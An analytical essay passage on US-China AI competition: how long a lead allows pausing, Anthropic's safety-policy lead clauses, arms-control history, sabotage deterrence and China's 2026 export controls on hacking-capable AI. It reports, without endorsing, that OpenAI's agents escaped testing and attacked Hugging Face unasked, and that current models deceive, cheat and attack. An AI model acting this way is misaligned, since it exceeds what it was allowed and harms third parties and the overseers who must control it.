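Automated AI research is the best reason to expect a single winner. If a model can do most of the work of designing its successor, the first developer to have such a model might move further and further ahead of everyone else. A few months would then matter a great deal, and e would be close to 1.

The models also differ on who can cause a disaster. In the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause one, but in an extension the loser's experiments are dangerous too. Both teams then take fewer precautions, because each bears the burden of its own caution alone but shares the benefit. Anthropic gives a similar reason for changing its safety policy.

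### How did Anthropic write its lead into its safety policy?

Before 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced that commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. Appendix A lists three situations in which Anthropic does accept obligations.

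| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it does |
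| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is much better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The first promise can end early, because it binds Anthropic only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps these three situations. It also keeps a statement, added in April, that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic describes the April changes as mostly clarifications, and considering a pause is much weaker than promising one.

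Version 3.4 calls a model "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it has plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power by nine in a year, doubling the speed means multiplying it by 81. The test is not met if AI tools merely make up for a slowdown with other causes. The first two promises therefore concern automated AI research, and a model that is dangerous only because it is good at hacking doesn't trigger them.

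Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if it paused while others continued without strong precautions, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the newest models. It concedes that this situation has not arisen yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

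This is a reasonable argument against an unconditional promise, but the new conditions leave a large gap. When several companies are nearly level, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that it alone is ahead, and it may not have strong evidence that all the others are safe. Without either, it has promised no delay. In the race models, the temptation to cut corners is also usually greatest when companies are nearly level.

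Another problem is that Anthropic judges its own lead. The policy doesn't define a "significant" lead in months, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. It also has a commercial interest in concluding that a competitor is close. Outside experts review its risk reports, but their listed tasks do not include checking the size of the lead, and a separate yearly review covers only procedure. To determine the lead, a reviewer would need access to competitors' unreleased models as well as Anthropic's.

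The second situation requires no lead, because Anthropic promises to be as careful as its competitors if they are careful. Near-equal rivals could make one another the same kind of conditional offer, so critics of the lead clause may give this situation too little credit.

Anthropic's policy can create a duty for the company when it has a lead, but other companies' policies treat competitors differently. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is vaguer. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if other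 developers do something similar.

### How long a delay does a lead allow?

In September 2026, Amodei went further than his company's policy and called for slower progress across the industry. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

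He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the danger. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can study how these faults arise and how to prevent them. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step of his plan, which is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but it did not commit to slowing down alone.

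In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). This is the race model with an enmity of 1, in which the follower spends no time on safety and the leader can spend no more time on it than its lead.

With a seven-month lead, American companies could stop completely for seven months, work at half speed for 14, or work at three-quarters speed for 28. Each option would delay a given capability by seven months compared with full speed. Amodei wants an extra year or two, so under his own rule the lead is at least five months too short. He therefore also wants a longer lead and, as his third step, some coordination with authoritarian governments.

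The argument depends mostly on China's development being "unpaced". Amodei may be right that China would not choose to slow down, but its companies might do so involuntarily.

### Do followers slow down when the leader does?

ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to avoid the wind. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without distillation and other borrowing. It examines how two kinds of American slowdown would affect them.

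In the first, the American government limits what laboratories may use, for example by capping their computing power or restricting the use of AI to do AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would use up much of the American lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that, by IFP's estimate, a laboratory loses only a little over three months each time it halves its compute. Halving compute would therefore use up about half the present lead, and cutting it by three-quarters would use up nearly all of it.

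In the second, laboratories keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before they release it. ChinaTalk argues that this would preserve the real lead and might lengthen it, because if American companies hold a model back for six months, Chinese companies have to wait six more months to learn from it. The American companies would lose some revenue, though according to ChinaTalk, probably not all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

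These figures also give a rough limit on how long American laboratories could stop completely without being overtaken. If they released their best models and then stopped, Chinese laboratories could keep learning from those models and would catch up in about seven months. If they kept their best models to themselves, catching up could take perhaps up to 13 or 14 months. Amodei's extra year fits within that range, but two years does not. With a seven-month lead, American laboratories could stop for twelve months without being overtaken only if the stop also delayed Chinese laboratories by at least five months.

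ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement with China. Its figures support this for moderate delays, but the second scenario has a serious weakness.

Holding back releases does not prevent accidents that happen before a release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in OpenAI's own testing, and a laboratory that keeps building at full speed for longer without releasing its models could have more such accidents. So although holding back releases gives up less of the lead than other kinds of delay, it also does the least about the danger that worries Amodei most.

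Theft is a problem in both scenarios. If a company holds back a model for six more months, spies have six more months to steal its weights, and a thief who gets them can use the model without waiting for its release. Chinese laboratories could also respond to the loss of American models by doing more of their own research. That would slow them down at first but make them less dependent on American progress, so a second American delay might gain less time than the first.

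Automated research could also undermine the first scenario. IFP's estimate comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI comes to do most of it, a ban on using AI for research could set American laboratories back by far more than a few months, unless Chinese laboratories lack models good enough to take advantage.

### Does computing power matter more than months?

Parrack thinks that measuring the United States' lead in months leaves out its main advantage, a ninefold lead in computing power. He thinks this advantage would let the country cap the computing power used for research without being overtaken.

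He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. Research speed therefore grows roughly with the square root of computing power. The American laboratory could match the Chinese one's speed with about 29% of its computing power and use the other 71% for safety, security and customers. If it used 57% for research, twice what the Chinese laboratory uses, its research would still be about 1.4 times as fast.

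Parrack's ratio is well below the 16 to one that IFP gives for top laboratories, so he isn't relying on the most favourable estimate. But he compares a single American company with a single Chinese one. Suppose China has four equal laboratories and its government makes them pool their machines. Together they would have about 14% more computing power than the leading American laboratory, and America would lose its advantage unless its companies pooled their machines too. Pooling would be awkward for China because its companies use different chips in different places, but American companies would have to deal with competition law and their own rivalry.

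Parrack argues that even if China caught up in research, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over as China. If three American companies each used that amount, the ratio would still be 15.

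Having more AIs than a rival helps less in hacking than in most other work. Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker, but extra defenders can't make a water utility install patches sooner.

The possibility of theft, however, supports Parrack's argument more than it weakens it. He points out that a lead of months means little if China can steal a model's weights and catch up overnight. He also cites RAND's finding that laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a state. But even with stolen weights, China would have only a ninth of the computing power to run them on. Slower development would also give companies time to improve their security, if they use it for that.

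Parrack adds that pacing may slow a developer less than it seems to, because accidents also cause delays. By October 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back weeks or months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. The argument is plausible for small reductions in speed, but it cannot justify a year's delay, since no accident so far has delayed a company for nearly that long.

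Automated research makes computing power more valuable, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, but it also makes mistakes more serious. If a new model triples the speed of research, a laboratory that gets it seven months before its rival makes 21 months of progress in that time while the rival makes seven. If American companies slowed down just before this point and a Chinese company reached it first, a ninefold advantage in chips might not let them catch up quickly. Parrack's cap would therefore need good information about how much research China is doing, which is much harder to observe than its chip purchases.

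### Will any lead feel large enough?

Qian doubts that Americans will ever agree that they are far enough ahead to slow down. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should first extend its lead and would then feel more comfortable with pacing. She asked how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

She thinks the difficulty is mainly psychological. The measured gap has stayed at several months, yet people still say that China is catching up, because they keep adding other areas to the comparison. If China is behind in models, it may be ahead in engineers, electricity, data or how widely its businesses use AI, and each of these can become a new reason to put off slowing down.

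Qian answers several of these worries with figures. Raw data, where China's surveillance is said to give it an advantage, matters mostly in the first stage of training, and laboratories in both countries draw on much the same internet for that stage. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. She cites an estimate that the first stage will account for 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024. China also has trouble attracting researchers from American companies, partly because its laboratories pay about an eighth as much.

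In the missile race of the 1950s, the United States believed it was behind when it was ahead, which supports Qian's view that fear can persist even when the facts don't justify it. But some of the caution today is reasonable. Estimates of the gap range from four to nine months, and theft could remove it without warning. A government that expects automated research to produce a single winner should want a margin for error. Her reassurances are also most convincing for a short delay. Over several years, China could build more chip factories, and its plentiful electricity would then be a much bigger advantage.

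Anthropic has named a target, a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but it has not promised to slow down when the lead reaches that size, and its safety policy does not define "significant". A target would be more useful if it came with an obligation to slow down. For instance, a law could require American companies to cap their research whenever independent tests put Chinese models at least six months behind, and could lift the cap if the gap fell below four months.

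Such a rule would make it harder to change the target later, but it would need tests that both supporters and opponents of pacing trust. Chinese companies could defeat it by keeping their best models secret, although most of them currently release models quickly. American companies would have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, so the government could not leave the measurement to them.

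## Can rivals of similar strength both gain from the same limits?

A country that slows down alone uses up its lead, but it keeps the lead if its rival slows down equally. Rivals can agree to limit each other's strength or to keep a dangerous capability from everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union did both with nuclear weapons. By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had accepted no common limit on it. But both governments and several of their companies had taken steps that resemble an agreement to keep hacking tools from third parties.

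### When did the nuclear rivals limit each other?

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors could travel freely, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted that December, and the plan was never adopted. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

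The American monopoly made this offer harder to accept. If the agreement had collapsed after a few years, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union would have stopped before learning how. The Soviet Union also refused when President Johnson proposed in January 1964 to freeze the number of long-range missiles and bombers, at a time when the United States was far ahead. Formal talks began only in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up.

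Those talks produced two agreements in May 1972. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union had more launchers and the United States had more warheads and bombers, so neither was clearly ahead. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend only two sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each. Limiting defences made sense because a shield that stops 300 missiles gives the other side a reason to build 300 more, and both countries then spend a lot of money without becoming safer.

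These cases count against the claim that a rival makes concessions only when it is well behind. But they are few, and Stalin might have turned away foreign inspectors whatever the balance of power. SALT I was modest, since it did not limit warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union both added thousands of them over the following years. Unequal rivals have also agreed on limits. In 1922 Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each kept, and the treaty lasted until the end of 1936.

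A lead does help in such a bargain, because it gives the leader time to notice cheating. Suppose the United States and China both agree to develop AI at half speed, and China secretly continues at full speed. China gains half a month on the United States every month. If the United States starts seven months ahead, it has 14 months to find out before China catches up. If the two start even, China is three months ahead after half a year. Near-equal rivals therefore need better inspections, unless neither would mind being a few months behind.

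The same lead looks to Beijing like a reason to refuse limits. China would stay seven months behind if both sides complied, and would fall further behind if the United States secretly cheated.

### Why is arms control so rare?

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why two rival countries keep paying for an arms race when both would save money by stopping. They blame the difficulty of inspection. Each country has to see enough to catch the other cheating, but what it sees may also help it win a war. Often, any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal too much for the inspected country to be safe.

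Suppose a country hides 100 missiles and needs 60 of them to survive a surprise attack. Its rival wants to inspect half of the possible hiding places to be confident there are no extra missiles. The inspectors would learn where about 50 missiles are, which would leave only about 50 safe, so the country refuses. If it needed only 40 to survive, the two could agree.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed UN inspectors for years, although it had destroyed most of its banned weapons. It feared that the inspectors would help the United States choose targets and that Iran would learn how weak Iraq had become.

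In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union were already using satellites to count each other's missile silos, so verifying SALT I exposed almost nothing new. But satellite images couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, which is one reason the agreement didn't limit warheads.

AI is harder to check by satellite. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are running existing models for customers or training a new one. An inspector could find out by examining the code and the records of what the chips did, but a competitor would want to copy these, and a spy might learn from them how to break in.

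Parity eases this trade-off somewhat, because inspectors learn fewer useful techniques when their own country already has most of them. But it also means that a small violation can put the cheater ahead, so the inspections have to be more thorough.

Rivals would find it nearly impossible to count each other's hacking tools, because inspectors who are shown an exploit can patch the flaw it uses, whereas a missile still works after inspection. Two countries could instead promise not to attack certain targets, such as hospitals, which doesn't require inspecting exploits. They would then have to work out who was behind each attack, which hackers are good at hiding.

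### Could AI chips report on themselves?

In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a way to check AI development without reading anyone's code. Each AI chip would come with a second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case, to provide verifiable information about what the chip has done or will do. For example, it might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing the data or the finished model.

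Neither country would trust a device that the other had designed. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One of their solutions is a joint design in which engineers from both sides have to justify every choice. Another is to fit two processors, one from each side, and lock the chip whenever their outputs differ. This would increase the security overhead, but they think a rise from 5% to 10% would be tolerable.

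International staff would also watch the factories and test about one finished device in a thousand. If a country slipped 1,000 tampered devices into production, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 5,000, the chance would be over 99%, but with ten, it would be only 1%.

This suits limits on training much better than limits on hacking. Secretly training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but running a finished model to carry out attacks takes only a few. According to Aarne and Petrie, a single compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

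Another difficulty is that the many AI chips already in use have no such processor. Governments would have to register them all, and smugglers have already shown how easily governments can lose track of chips. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to keep looking for secret stockpiles. They think a basic version could spread fairly quickly but that very high confidence would take longer.

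*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests a software version of the same idea, in which an AI system would examine the code inside a data centre and report only whether the facility was complying. The paper calls this speculative but increasingly plausible. Each side would have to reveal much less, but both would first have to agree that the inspecting AI was honest and that nobody could fool it.

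### Would threats of sabotage work instead?

Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that governments would keep a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. They expect rivals to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate.

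Suppose China learns that an American project is close to building an AI far stronger than anything China has. The Americans could use it to dominate China, or they could lose control of it and endanger everyone. China could therefore start with espionage and go on to secret sabotage, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself. American leaders know China could do this, so they don't start the project.

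MAIM doesn't require a lead, since each side only has to be able to sabotage the other's project. Hendrycks and colleagues think superpowers won't accept a big disadvantage in AI, so an attempt to get far ahead could provoke that sabotage. If they are right, the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic wants could be dangerous.

An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, while a saboteur has to succeed before the rival's project is finished. Suppose a government values success at 100 and would lose 20 if someone wrecked its project. It will go ahead unless the chance of sabotage is above 83%, and few intelligence agencies could promise such a high chance. If the rival also threatened wider retaliation that raised the loss to 200, a chance of just over 33% would be enough to deter the government, but it would then be deterred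 mainly by the threat of a larger conflict.

When a state should act is also unclear. A missile launch is visible, whereas AI companies add chips and improve their models every month. If China waits for proof that a project is dangerous, it may act too late, but if it acts early, it may attack a data centre that was only serving customers. An attack on American soil could also start a war between two nuclear powers.

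Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which helps saboteurs keep their work secret. But if a state can't tell sabotage from an ordinary fault, it may also blame its rival for an accident and strike back.

Spying through software flaws also conflicts with repairing them. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single zero-day in an iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. An agency that wants to keep this option has to leave the flaw unrepaired in its own country as well.

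They propose making the arrangement safer by having governments state in advance which actions they would respond to and how, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless data centre. Inspections would help a lot, but they bring back the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Threats of sabotage may well discourage a single enormous, visible project, but they seem much less useful against the steady competition of 2026, in which no single step looks decisive.

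### How did the superpowers keep the bomb from others?

The United States and the Soviet Union began to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons while they were still racing to build more of their own. In 1967 they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature the next year. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them, in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament.

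India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States. The next year, seven countries that sold nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. The members of this group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, agreed to require their customers to accept inspections and to be careful about selling plants that can produce material for bombs.

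The two superpowers also shared intelligence. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Moscow told Washington, several Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and it called off the test. South Africa still built six bombs, which it later dismantled, so even joint superpower pressure had limits.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman treat this cooperation as a kind of cartel. Just as competing companies may cooperate to keep a new company out of the market, two rival powers can agree to keep the bomb from weaker countries, including their own allies. Each might like a trusted ally to have the bomb, but it gives that up because the other does the same.

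Such a cartel requires both members to be well ahead of everyone they want to exclude, but neither has to be ahead of the other. Frontier AI comes fairly close to meeting this condition because the United States and China control most of the computing power used for it.

This kind of bargain is easier to verify. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, anyone can download and test it without inspecting a data centre. Governments could still secretly pass a model to hackers they protect. But much of the danger comes from public releases, which rivals can mostly check without exposing each other's secrets.

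### What if one supplier stays out?

A cartel has trouble when a capable supplier stays out, because that supplier gains the customers the members turn away. If four companies could sell an unrestricted hacking model to 1,000 criminal groups and three refuse, the fourth can sell to all 1,000.

China was once a nuclear supplier outside the cartel. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. In the early 1980s it reportedly gave Pakistan enriched uranium and a bomb design. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so one supplier outside the cartel led to another.

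The remaining members still caused a delay, because a buyer needs years to build factories and train people to run them, even with help. A downloaded AI model works the same day, so a single open release can permanently end the protection, at least up to the level of the published model.

Rivals that hold back gain only as much time as a rival that doesn't hold back needs to catch up with them. If the United States restricted every American model but Chinese companies did not hold back, it would gain only the four to seven months by which Chinese open-weight models trail. The Chinese steps of late 2026 matter for this reason.

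### What would China's export ban cover?

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export bans and restrictions. Of these, 23 concern AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six proposed bans and 17 proposed restrictions among these 23. Companies need a licence to export a restricted technology.

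According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), one of the bans covers AI that writes malicious code or keeps changing it to avoid detection, if the AI passes certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps to find vulnerabilities would need only a licence. This distinction is sensible because defenders need to find flaws too, but finding them is also part of an attacker's work.

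Frontier models would also need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three tests, any one of which is enough.

| Test for a controlled model | Chinese models affected in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training with at least 10²⁶ operations | None released so far, since the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least two trillion parameters (weights) | Four, including Kimi K3 |
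| A place in the world's top ten for performance, use, safety or other measures | Unclear, because rankings differ |

The rules would leave open-weight models mostly unrestricted, because they don't apply to technology that is already public and the government promises automatic licences for open-source releases. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an article in a state newspaper, describes this as approval on filing. Technology that is banned outright presumably can't get an automatic licence, but it isn't clear whether the ban covers a general model that happens to be good at writing malicious code. If it doesn't, the ban would miss the models that attackers are most likely to use. ChinaTalk notes that companies also have a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

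The ban was still a proposal in early December. The public consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, describes the rules as proposed. One part took effect immediately, on 16 October, and requires exporters to register with the commerce ministry before transferring any of the 40 technologies abroad. The government can therefore see who is exporting what, but registration doesn't ban the transfers.

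### Have Chinese companies made their models worse at hacking?

Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that several Chinese companies had reduced what their models can do for attackers. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's newest Qwen model also has weaker offensive abilities, and the company did not publish the model's weights. In August, Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the model's weights.

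These companies had good reason to worry. The American security company CrowdStrike said in October hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson report. This shows that attackers use Chinese open-weight models, but not how much the model helped them or whether they could have done the same with an older one.

The reductions may be less effective than they sound. One method is to leave material about attacks out of the training data. The founder of a Chinese AI safety company told Bloomberg that this was a good balance between cost and effect but not perfect. A model that programs very well may still learn much of the skill needed for attacks. If its weights are public, someone can also train it further on the missing material. Older models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 remain available to anyone who has downloaded them, so the new policy can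 keep only later improvements from attackers.

AISI and CAISI could run a fairly simple outside test by giving K3.1 Pro the same browser flaws on which K3 scored 32%. If the new model is better at programming but scores only 15%, the company has probably removed some real cyber capability. But if a few days of extra training brought the score back above 30%, the removal would provide very little protection.

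### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI".

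A channel for reporting incidents could be useful even if neither side limits anything. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick and credible warning could prevent retaliation, which benefits both sides whether they are nearly equal or years apart.

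The details were still missing in the autumn. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and both would then need a common threshold for passing on a warning. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer on each side.

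Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must take part in any military decision made with AI, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. The agreement Bessent described goes further than the one Presidents Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which said humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would be very hard to verify, because even an officer who approved every AI suggestion would count as taking part.

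UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue. Bessent had earlier said he expected to exchange good practices for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing practices is closer to a common limit than anything else on the agenda, because two countries can't agree on which models are too dangerous to release until they measure the danger in the same way.

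The talks also give some support to the view that controls require a lead. According to The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Analyst Chris McGuire similarly argues that cooperation is difficult because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A lead may therefore help to start talks, as long as the leader feels safe and the follower doesn't think their purpose is to keep it in second place. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, which is unlikely to have reassured Beijing on that point.

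### Reciprocity, self-interest or business?

China's commerce ministry says it wants to keep malicious AI tools from "non-state actors or malicious entities", in the words of Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. A cartel of rivals that kept such tools from third parties would have the same purpose. But similar behaviour on both sides doesn't prove that either is responding to the other, and several motives could explain the same steps.

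| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | China tightens its rules when the United States does, and relaxes them if American limits disappear |
| National interest | China enforces the ban on malicious code whatever the United States does |
| Commercial strategy | Companies keep their weights private but sell the same hacking functions to paying customers |
| Bargaining power | Licences depend on the buyer's country more than on the danger of the tool |

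The timing is weak evidence for reciprocity. The draft appeared three weeks after the September summit, but officials probably needed longer to write detailed thresholds for 40 technologies. Z.ai's reviews came even earlier. Neither government has publicly made its restrictions on hacking tools conditional on the other's.

China's national interest explains its export ban on malicious code well. China has hospitals and power stations to protect, and a criminal abroad could use a Chinese tool against them. The ban also leaves Chinese agencies free to use such tools themselves. Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that follows hacking in Asia, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets, which would give it another reason to keep them from foreigners.

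ChinaTalk thinks the rules for frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, while those for cyber tools are mainly meant to protect state security. Other parts of the October package seem aimed more at gaining bargaining power. For example, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* argues that controls on tunnelling machines would hurt India most. A government that uses licences for bargaining could give up its limits on AI in exchange for, say, access to chips, and third parties would then lose the protection those limits gave them.

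Alibaba seems the most likely to have had business motives, because a company that keeps its weights private can charge everyone who uses the model and avoid questions about export rules. But Tencent and Moonshot gain little revenue by making a model worse at attacks, except perhaps from cautious foreign customers. They more likely feared their own government, since they acted soon after it published the draft.

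Most plausibly, the two countries are acting separately on interests that happen to overlap. Acting separately can still protect hospitals, and each side can keep it up without trusting the other. But it is fragile, because if a Chinese company sees a rival gain users with an unrestricted model, neither the company nor its government has an agreement to cite.

The strongest evidence of reciprocity would be a sacrifice that only makes sense if the other side makes it too. For instance, Beijing could refuse an automatic licence to a popular open-weight model because it failed a test that American companies also have to pass. The planned exchange of testing methods could produce such a test, which each country could then run on the other's public models without sending inspectors abroad.
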